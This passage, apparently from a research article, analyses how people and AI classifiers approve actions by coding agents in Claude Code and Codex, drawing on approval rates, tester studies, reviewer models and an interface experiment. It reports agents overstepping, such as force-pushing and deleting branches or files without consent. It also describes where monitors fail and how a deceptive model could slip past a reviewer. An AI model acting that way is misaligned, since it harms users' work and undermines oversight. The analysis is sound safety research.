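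Anthropic omits the "don't ask again" option whenever the prompt can't show everything the option would allow. This can happen with a harmless command, so the missing option is not a reliable sign of danger. Other products' prompts are no more helpful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line.

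### Approval rates of 93 and 97 per cent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent without explaining the rise. By June, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Both practices remove easy approvals from the count, so they should have lowered the rate.

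An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect overseer would approve 99 per cent of prompts if one in 100 proposed something dangerous. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many people approve by reflex. One reason is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Differences between plans and commands weaken that comparison. People often reject a plan because they want it changed, and the prompt invites them to say how, whereas a command is usually one small step in work they have already asked for. Still, the 39 per cent rejection rate shows that users do push back when a request concerns what they want done.

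Better evidence of unexamined approvals comes from a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In the survey, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61 per cent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70 per cent of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others.

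Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were an exception. They were less likely to approve four kinds of action without checking them, including destructive commands and changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely both to inspect comparisons and to check actions before approving them. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

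Approval fatigue is the usual explanation for such habits. The term appears in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an earlier article on restricting what an agent can access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may come from habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore infer permission from approvals that users gave only because they were tired.

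Some users may have changed how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This can correct a project that is heading in the wrong direction, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

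### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Approval rates can't show whether people refuse the right commands, because nobody knows how many of the commands were dangerous. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

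Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, the model that reviews actions in automatic mode, blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other two numbers in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
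|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have caught little that the classifier missed. They refused only 5 per cent of the 116 commands that it allowed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Perhaps those 116 looked less dangerous to people as well.

Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Research on habituation would predict this decline, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because roughly five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session. If everyone had stayed as alert as the testers were early on, about 179 would have refused instead of 143.

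The dangerous prompt almost certainly carried no severity marking, because the standard prompt has none and the study changed only the text. The experiment measured how well people work out severity from a command. It provides little evidence of how they would respond to a red border, a forced delay or a plain statement of what they would lose. Such signals might have helped a great deal or hardly at all. At the Boston hospital, prescribers responded to severe and moderate alerts in almost the same way, despite the different colours and labels.

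To find out, the vendor could repeat the experiment, showing some testers the plain prompt and others a marked one. It would have to mark some harmless commands too, because a label that appeared only once, on the dangerous command, would work better in the study than in daily use. The vendor should also count how often testers refuse harmless commands. Anthropic does not report this figure, so it is unclear how much of the 13.6 per cent reflects good judgement and how much reflects a general tendency to refuse.

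The setting was artificial in ways that probably lowered the refusal rate. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and if they assumed that the test environment was disposable, approving was a reasonable way to get on with the job. In studies of browser warnings, people likewise dismissed many more warnings in the laboratory than at home. Some testers may also have lacked the expertise to recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the article but paid developers in a chart caption, and a professional tester may rarely use a command line. Other factors may have raised the refusal rate, since people often take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and the planted dangerous actions may have been more obvious than real ones.

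Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to justify making automatic mode the default, and reported in the same article that business customers who use this mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. That does not make the counts wrong, and the artificial setting cannot easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the study compared the classifier with Anthropic's existing prompt, not with a better one, so the result supports replacing that prompt more strongly than it supports giving up on prompts.

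### A classifier in place of most prompts

Anthropic responded by having the classifier handle most approvals. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions now start in automatic mode by default on every plan. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's special configuration for American health privacy law.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code normally lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the user can see and reverse the edits through version control, which keeps a project's earlier versions. The classifier reviews most other actions, including commands that change something and requests to the internet. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations.

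The review has two stages. First, the model quickly decides whether to block the action, and it is told to block when in doubt. If its answer is to block, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
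| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's records, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared copy of a project.

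The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. That may be sensible if it keeps people from switching the system off. The 17 per cent miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to detect.

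In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The classifier identified the force-push as dangerous but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action.

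In these cases the assessor rated severity correctly, and the mistake came in turning that rating into a decision to allow or block the action. The overseer was never asked whether "clean up" included overwriting the branch, though they would have known at once.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks and recommended changes, after which its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that automatic mode missed 81 per cent of dangerous actions when they deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear. They consider this workload fundamentally different from Anthropic's.

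Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Careful review may well work better than the classifier, but nobody has measured it, and the testers' results suggest that a person who sees only the standard prompt may not review carefully.

### Scoring harm from 0 to 10

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model score the harm, on its scale from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or higher, where 7 is the level of deleting production data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode.

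These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 automatic ones, including all ten harmful sessions in each mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.5 per cent even though the modes were equally dangerous. Automatic sessions could plausibly be flagged more often because they can run longer and contain more actions. Users also choose their mode, and some may follow Anthropic's advice and keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison therefore adds only modest support to the tester study.

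The scale is more relevant to severity signals than the comparison is. It shows that Anthropic can rate how bad an action is separately from whether the user wanted it, yet the standard prompt displays neither rating. Scores given in advance would be less accurate than scores given after a session, which can draw on what actually happened. But even a rough rating could distinguish an action on a scratch file from one on a production database.

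### An illustration with 1,000 prompts

The following calculation is only an illustration because it combines separate measurements. The detection rates come from the tester study, the false-alarm rate comes from the sessions of Anthropic's staff, and the share of dangerous commands is an assumption.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 permission prompts are for dangerous commands. People who refuse 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would let about 8.6 through. A classifier that blocks 89 per cent would let about 1.1 through, or 1.7 at the 17 per cent miss rate for overeager actions. It would also block about four of the 990 safe commands (0.4 per cent).

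The classifier blocks about 13 commands in all, and 69 per cent of those blocks are correct. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 18 per cent of blocks would be correct. It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, but many of those, such as sending an email to a customer, are harmless.

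If Claude Code showed the overseer an ordinary prompt for each of the 13 blocked commands, the overseer would have far less to read than with 1,000 prompts. But the testers approved 85 per cent of the commands that the classifier had blocked. At that rate, about 7.6 of the 8.9 dangerous commands it caught would still run. Adding the 1.1 it missed gives 8.7, no better than having no classifier. People would probably take more care over 13 prompts than over 1,000, but even the testers' early refusal rate of 17 per cent would change the result little. A company that passes its most dangerous cases to a person therefore can't use the same prompt for them as for everything else.

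### The prompts that remain

Claude Code mostly avoids this problem by not asking the user for permission. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. At the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May had at least one blocked action.

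Prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, regardless of how severe the blocked actions are. Three blocked attempts at a minor action can bring up a prompt, while a single blocked attempt to delete a production database produces only a notification. This is safe because the deletion doesn't run, but it means the overseer can infer little from a prompt about how bad the action could be. Approving the prompted action also switches automatic mode back on, so a careless approval both allows an action the classifier may have had good reason to block and removes the next few prompts.

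Claude Code also asks for permission the first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside the project folder, and before any command for which the user has requested a prompt. Even an overseer who sees only a few prompts a week may find that most are routine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation in which fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

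The few serious prompts should look different from the rest and state the harm, because people seem bad at inferring it from a command. They should also ask whether the user consents to the action, since the classifier is bad at inferring consent. For the force-push, the prompt might read: "You asked to clean up the pull request. This would overwrite two commits by a colleague on the shared branch. Did you mean that?" The overseer can answer without knowing what a force-push is. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This suggests that people are more ready to judge what they meant than what a command does, though nobody seems to have tested a prompt based on this.

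Claude Code already has some of the facts such a prompt would need. Before the reset in (b), it checks for unsaved edits and passes the result to the classifier. It could also show that result to the overseer. For most blocked actions, it records which rule applied, such as the one against sending private data out. Showing the rule could help the overseer know what kind of harm to look for, much as a hospital's auditory icon does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that prompts showing commands instead of their effects had contributed to 31 of 290 reported incidents.

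How overseers approve actions could also change. When a user permits a blocked action in conversation, Anthropic requires the message to name the action and the specific detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough without the branch. A permission prompt accepts a bare yes, but for the deletion in (d) it could instead have the overseer type the name of the database, which would at least require reading it. After many such requests, people might copy the name without thinking, so the step should be reserved for actions near the top of the harm scale.

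Rare prompts also reach people who have stopped following the work. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. An overseer who returns after two hours may not know why the agent is touching a database, so the prompt has to include the original request, the steps that led to the action, and the harm the action could do.

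## Risk labels in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and a rival of Claude Code, had a risk rating in its approval prompt for about seven weeks in late 2025. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default lets the agent change files only in the project folder and blocks internet access. When the sandbox blocks a command, Codex can ask the overseer for permission to run it outside. On 24 October 2025, the developer Eric Traut added an experimental risk label to that request in *Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy* (Traut, 2025).

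### The label of October 2025

Codex sent the blocked command to a language model, which returned a one- or two-sentence summary, a risk level and any of seven risk categories, such as data deletion or data exfiltration (sending data out without permission). The prompt then showed a line such as "Risk: HIGH (data deletion)". LOW was green, MEDIUM was cyan and HIGH was red. The medical alarm standard uses cyan only for low-priority alarms.

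| Level | Examples in the model's instructions |
|---|---|
| Low | Listing files, printing settings |
| Medium | Changing project files, installing packages, downloading from trusted sources |
| High | Deleting or overwriting data, sending out secrets, gaining extra privileges, turning off security controls |

These examples sort commands by type rather than by consequence, so deleting the dependency folder in (a) and deleting customer records in (d) both count as deleting data.

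The model also had little information. Traut ran it in a new conversation so that the existing one would not influence the rating, which excluded the agent's own account of the command but also the user's request. The model received the command, the error message, the working folder and the sandbox settings, and it had no tools for looking at files. It could not have found out whether the reset in (b) would destroy unsaved edits, and its instructions were to choose the most cautious level that the evidence supported. If all four example actions had reached it, it would probably have rated (a), (b) and (d) "high", which is how priority inflation starts. It might have rated the invoice file in (c) lower, because the step that made the file dangerous was in the conversation the model did not receive.

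### Why OpenAI dropped it

Codex waited up to five seconds for the rating, then showed the overseer the ordinary prompt if none had arrived. By late November, updates to the underlying models had made the assessment time out "most of the time", according to a change note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code. Traut raised the limit, which was 15 seconds by 10 December, when Traut deleted the feature. *Removed experimental "command risk assessment" feature* (Traut, 2025) gives the reason as a "lukewarm reception during internal testing".

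It's unclear from that phrase what the testers disliked. They may have disliked the wait, since a developer can read a short command in much less than 15 seconds. They may have seen too few labels to form a view, because the repair came only two weeks before the removal. Or they may have learned nothing from the labels that they couldn't learn from the command. OpenAI has not published data on whether people refused more of the commands they should have refused when they saw a label, and a lukewarm reception wouldn't settle that. For example, the anaesthetists in Zurich liked their new alarm sounds much better but complained more that the sounds were too alike.

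The removal is therefore weak evidence against risk labels in general, but better evidence against slow ones. If a model takes several seconds to produce a label, the label has to be worth the wait on every prompt, including the many where the answer is obvious.

### From a label to a gatekeeper

In March 2026 OpenAI began having a model rate risk instead of a person. *Add guardian approval MVP* (2026) describes the first version, in which a separate reviewing agent scored each request from 0 to 100 and approved it only if the score was below 80. If the review failed for any reason, Codex refused the action. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* that by April the reviewer used four risk levels and also rated how far the user had authorised the action. Later that month OpenAI released the feature as an optional mode called Auto-review.

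Auto-review leaves the sandbox as it is and changes only who answers the requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer gets a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the relevant actions and their results, and the exact request, but not the acting agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, but it rarely does. Such a check would let it look for unsaved edits before (b).

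What happens next depends on the two ratings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Risk level | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Approves if the policy allows the action |
| High | Approves only if the user has authorised it sufficiently and no rule forbids it |
| Critical | Refuses |

The authorisation rating is "unknown", "low", "medium" or "high". An early version of the reviewer's instructions mixed this rating with the risk rating by telling the reviewer to mark an action as low or medium risk if the user had approved it after learning of a concrete risk. Suppose a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, and the user tells the agent to delete exactly those rows. Under the early instructions, the reviewer would have recorded the deletion as low or medium risk. With separate ratings, the reviewer can record it as high risk with high authorisation,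 and anyone who reads the log later can see how risky it was. If the user had only written "tidy up the database", the same deletion would be high risk with low authorisation, and the reviewer should refuse it.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the acting agent receives the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

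The Codex app still shows the overseer a list of reviews, each with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", and can show the risk level and authorisation rating beside it. The overseer therefore sees the risk label only after the reviewer has made its decision. If the reviewer wrongly rated an action as low risk, the overseer can discover the error from this list only after the action has started, which helps if the harm is reversible. Codex still asks the user directly before the agent operates other applications on the computer.

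The overseer can approve a refused action by choosing it from a list of up to ten recent ones. This permits one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer must assess again. The reviewer treats the overseer's approval as evidence, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its results a week after the release, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions in this sample from 720 to three,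 a factor of 240. OpenAI's general figure is roughly 200.

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests from March 2026 that users had approved | Approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Refused | 90.3% |
| Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | Refused | 99.3% |
| Difficult monitoring benchmark | At least one action in the run refused | 96.1% |

The first row measures agreement with users, not correctness. Trębacz and colleagues write that some users approve commands without fully understanding them, because of fatigue or lack of expertise, so some of the refusals in the remaining 0.9 per cent may have been right. The scoring in the last row is generous, because a reviewer that refused a harmless step in a dangerous run would still score a success. The middle rows use synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's real traffic. Anthropic's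 classifier missed 17 per cent of overeager actions, against about 10 per cent here, but Anthropic's cases were real, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

The figures also don't show how many refusals were justified. If two of the 720 requests were dangerous, a reviewer that catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests would stop 1.8 on average, and about five of its seven refusals would be false alarms. If seven were dangerous, it would stop 6.3 on average, and nearly all of its refusals would be correct. An overseer answering one of the three remaining prompts would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

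OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security or as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Accidental damage inside the sandbox also goes unreviewed. Codex can normally overwrite any ordinary file in the project folder without asking. If that file held two days of work with no other copy, the loss would be the same as in the bad version of (b), and no one would have rated the action.

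### Who should rate the action

In both the October label and Auto-review, the risk rating came from a model that was not itself doing the task. Ratings could also come from the acting agent, the author of the tool it uses, or a list of fixed rules, all of which would take less compute.

The acting agent knows most about why it wants to run a command, but OpenAI has optimised it to finish the user's task. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Even without that bias, the agent would repeat its own errors when rating its actions. If it mistakes the production database for a test copy, it will rate deleting rows from it as harmless. Two days after OpenAI added the first reviewer, Cunningham (2026), in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, changed Codex to give the reviewer the actual reason for a block when the agent wants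 to retry the blocked command. Codex does not present the agent's own justification as that reason.

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets tool authors label their tools in advance with annotations such as "read-only" or "destructive". Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool annotated as destructive, even if the author has also marked it as read-only. With Auto-review switched on, the reviewer can give that approval, so a person may not see the request.

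A tool's author knows what the tool can do but not what a particular call will do. A tool for deleting database rows gets the same annotation whether the agent removes one test entry or every customer. A general tool for running database queries may only read data in one call and erase a table in the next. The annotation also has no levels, and an author may forget it or leave it out so that the tool runs without interruptions. In (c), an honest author might see no reason to call the email tool destructive, since sending a file destroys nothing.

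Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and anyone can read them. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples from the company's own settings, including a rule that lets the agent run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect a company's servers without changing them. But a rule of this kind checks only how a command starts, not what it does, so this one also matches `kubectl get secrets`, which can retrieve stored passwords.

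Rules that forbid commands have the opposite weakness. They can miss a dangerous deletion because the same deletion can be written in many ways. Codex has a built-in detector for destructive commands. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI extended it to more forms of forced deletion on 16 July 2026, two days after the first reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files. A longer list catches more dangerous deletions, but it also catches more cases like (a).

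Users also write rules, and theirs can be worse. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a command runs a Python program, which could do almost anything. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

Only a separate model can consider the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the likely effect together. In (c) it could detect that the user asked for totals and the agent copied raw rows into report.csv, provided that the shortened record still includes the copying. But nobody can predict its ratings exactly. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed the wording of the reviewer's instructions in a release of 9 July 2026. The change was small, but it affected everyone who used the feature, because the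 reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads of code to a company's own private storage as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later and called the problem a "prompting regression" in the release note. Reviews also take time and money. OpenAI runs the reviewer on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, although it found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and what users wanted.

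Since these assessors fail on different actions, a company can catch more dangerous actions by combining them. Suppose two assessors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and the system stops an action if either flags it. Both miss only 1 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but 5 per cent if half of the actions one misses are also missed by the other. Two models from the same company, trained on similar data, probably miss many of the same actions, while a model and a tool annotation should have fewer misses in common. Combining assessors also produces more false alarms, because either one can raise them. A company could reasonably let a rule or an annotation raise an action's severity immediately, but require a check of the facts, such as whether the packages in (a) can be downloaded again, before lowering it.

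### How far raters agree

All of this assumes that there is a correct rating for the assessor to find. One way to test the assumption is to have several raters label the same actions independently. Simple agreement can mislead, since two people who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time even if they never look. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure for three or more raters, corrects for this:

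κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, averaged over the actions. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions.

Turan's three simulated reviewers reached a kappa of 0.52. If there were only two labels, each used half the time, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and this kappa would mean that a pair of raters disagreed on 24 per cent of actions. If 90 per cent of ratings were "safe", chance agreement would be 82 per cent, and the same kappa would mean disagreement on about 9 per cent. Kappa is therefore hard to compare between an ordinary week's log and a test set like Turan's, which is full of traps.

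In Turan's counts, the cautious reviewer called 42 fewer actions safe than the pragmatic one, so the two must have disagreed on at least a third of the set. Human agreement could be higher or lower than 0.52, because one language model played all three roles. The roles built in some disagreement, but unlike three real people, they all shared the same knowledge and blind spots.

When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to OpenAI's test of planted instructions, the share of cases that the reviewer refused fell from 99.3 to 90.2 per cent. They explain that the reviewer let cases through mostly because it didn't judge them serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. So people at OpenAI disagreed with the severity implied by the company's own test set. They give no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the nine-point drop was error and how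 much was a difference of opinion. The researchers may also have been more likely to agree if they already knew the reviewer's decision.

A company can measure how well people agree on severity before it puts a label on a prompt. Three or four future overseers could each rate 100 logged actions without seeing one another's answers. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement but treats every disagreement alike, so the company should also count how often one person rates an action "low" and another rates it "high". Those disagreements matter far more than ones between neighbouring levels. Disagreements will probably often come from a missing rule, such as whether a lost afternoon for one colleague counts as much as a lost afternoon for the user. If people still can't agree whether actions are "high" or "critical" after the rules are clear, the company should show overseers a single label for both.

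### A reviewer who gets tired

An accurate assessor also has to decide how many actions to pass to a person. Turan's penalty calculation, which favoured asking about nearly every action, assumed that the person would always stop a catastrophe. When Turan simulated a reviewer who gets worse as requests pile up, safety was highest when the reviewer was asked about fewer than all of the actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the assessor ranks eight of those ten among the 50 riskiest. Asking the overseer about all 1,000 actions instead of just those 50 raises the number of dangerous actions they see from eight to ten. But the overseer will refuse fewer dangerous actions on average if the extra requests reduce their chance of refusing each one by more than a fifth, because four-fifths of ten is eight.

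Turan's simulation had to assume how fast a reviewer tires, so it can't show whether the peak exists for real people or where it lies. Data from Anthropic's testers allow a rough check. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, an overseer would stop at most 1.4 dangerous actions with 50 prompts and about 0.5 with 1,000. If the rate stayed at 17 per cent throughout, asking about everything would stop 1.7, slightly more than asking only 50 times.

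The advantage of asking the overseer about fewer actions also depends on how well the assessor ranks them. If only two of the ten dangerous actions were in the assessor's top 50, the fresh overseer would stop about a third of one dangerous action on average, fewer than the tired overseer who saw every action.

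## Approval screens that show consequences

Instead of labeling an action's severity, an approval screen can describe the result and let the overseer judge how bad it is. A level such as "high" shows how bad an action could be but not what would happen. A category such as "data deletion", which Codex added to its label, helps only a little.

A one-word severity label doesn't show the overseer why an action is risky. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, uses the example of an email that an agent sends without permission. How bad this is depends on whether the email contains a scheduling error or leaked passwords, who receives it, how many people receive it, and whether anyone can recall it. Two emails might both deserve a "high" label, one because it would go to every employee and the other because it contains a password. The overseer needs to know the reason,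 because they would fix the first email by shortening the list of recipients and the second by deleting the password.

### Harm spread over several screens

The result of an action often depends on facts that are not in the request. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 office tasks for agents in which every page is harmless by itself. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client called Mei Lin. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The page for the session describes a hot tub at 40 °C.

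To check that no single page revealed the danger, two annotators judged 216 individual pages. They saw a risk in 2 of 144 judgements of pages that appeared only in the harmful version of a task, and in 3 of 144 judgements of pages from the harmless version. When they read the whole harmful task, they recognised the risk in all 70 judgements they were sure of, and they never chose to carry out the task as asked.

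The researchers deliberately put the facts on different pages, so the audit can't show how common such harm is. But the same two annotators who noticed almost nothing when they saw single pages judged the full tasks very well. An overseer who sees only the request to send report.csv in (c) is in the same position as an annotator who sees only a single page.

Putting the two facts next to each other may not be enough. In a small pilot with AI agents instead of people, one model took the harmful action in 94 per cent of runs when the facts were on separate screens and in 93 per cent when they were on the same screen. Adding a sentence that stated the conflict reduced this to 71 per cent. With more reasoning, the same model took the harmful action in 67 per cent of runs with both facts on one screen and in 25 per cent with the sentence added. People may behave differently, but the pilot is a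 reason to state consequences in full.

### Commands and their effects

The effect of even a single command can be hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a line of script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result, though the only change was that one word. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files directly. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`.

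Of the reported cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40 per cent were unrecoverable. The share among all mishaps is probably lower, because people may be less likely to post about a file they recovered. Many of the users would not have seen better prompts. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports and uninformative prompts to 31, although some users may have turned prompts off because the prompts were uninformative.

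The interface can find out what a command does by running it on trial. The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent modified, deleted or renamed, and can discard all the changes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar trial run for coding agents, but there the report of effects goes to a model instead of a person. That model must also look for anything the command sets up to run later, such as at the next startup, because the trial run would not show its effects.

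Trial runs work for the deletion in (a) and the reset in (b). They can also work for (d), since many databases can carry out a deletion provisionally, count the affected rows and then cancel the deletion. They don't work for (c), because nobody can take back a file once the auditor has it.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for cases like (c). They distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as sending money to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. People can recognise a cumulative violation, such as sending report.csv to the permitted auditor, only by relating the request to earlier steps.

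The screen follows four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The user's original instruction, including "summary totals only", appears word for word at the top, so the overseer doesn't have to remember it.
- **Show the exact action.** A card lists the tool, file and recipient, which come from a separate monitor and not from the agent's own description. If any of these change after approval, the monitor checks the action again.
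- **Put the consequence together.** Just above the buttons, a statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send it to the approved auditor.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The screen highlights the two earlier events behind the statement, and the overseer can open them. If evidence is missing, the screen shows the gap.

The monitor can generate such statements because it tracks where each file came from. When an agent writes a new file after reading several others, the monitor lists all of them as possible sources, even if the agent copied from only one.

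The wording for (c) could still be clearer, for example "This file contains 312 raw invoice rows." A correct file of totals would also be "built from" raw invoice rows, since the agent has to add them up, so an overseer has to open the earlier event to learn that the agent selected the rows instead of the totals.

The statement doesn't call the action a violation, although the monitor classifies each action internally as allowed, a violation or unknown. Hossain and colleagues omitted the verdict partly because they wanted to compare the Ledger with a log containing the same facts, and a verdict would have given Ledger users extra information. Omitting it also leaves the overseer to compare the effect with the instruction, which makes sense if the monitor might be wrong or the user might have changed their mind.

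### Eighty reviewers and four interfaces

The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media. Each used one of four interfaces to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. That gave 960 decisions. Each interface had 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on harmless ones.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) | Brier score |
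|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50 per cent sure" gives a score of 0.25.

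Most of the gain came from adding information. People approved 27 fewer unsafe requests with the full log than with the short description, and a further ten fewer with the Ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the log. The 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the Ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. The evidence that the Ledger saves time is slightly stronger. It was about five seconds faster than the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

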